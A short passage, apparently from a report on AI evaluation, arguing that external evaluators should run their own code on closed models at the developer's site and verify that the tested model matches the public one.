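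To check the reading independently, evaluators need to run their own code on the closed model, with their own prompts and controls. They could do this on the developer's computers, so the weights would not have to leave the company. They would still need to confirm that they are testing the model the public uses, and the comparison of final margins in the first check would help.
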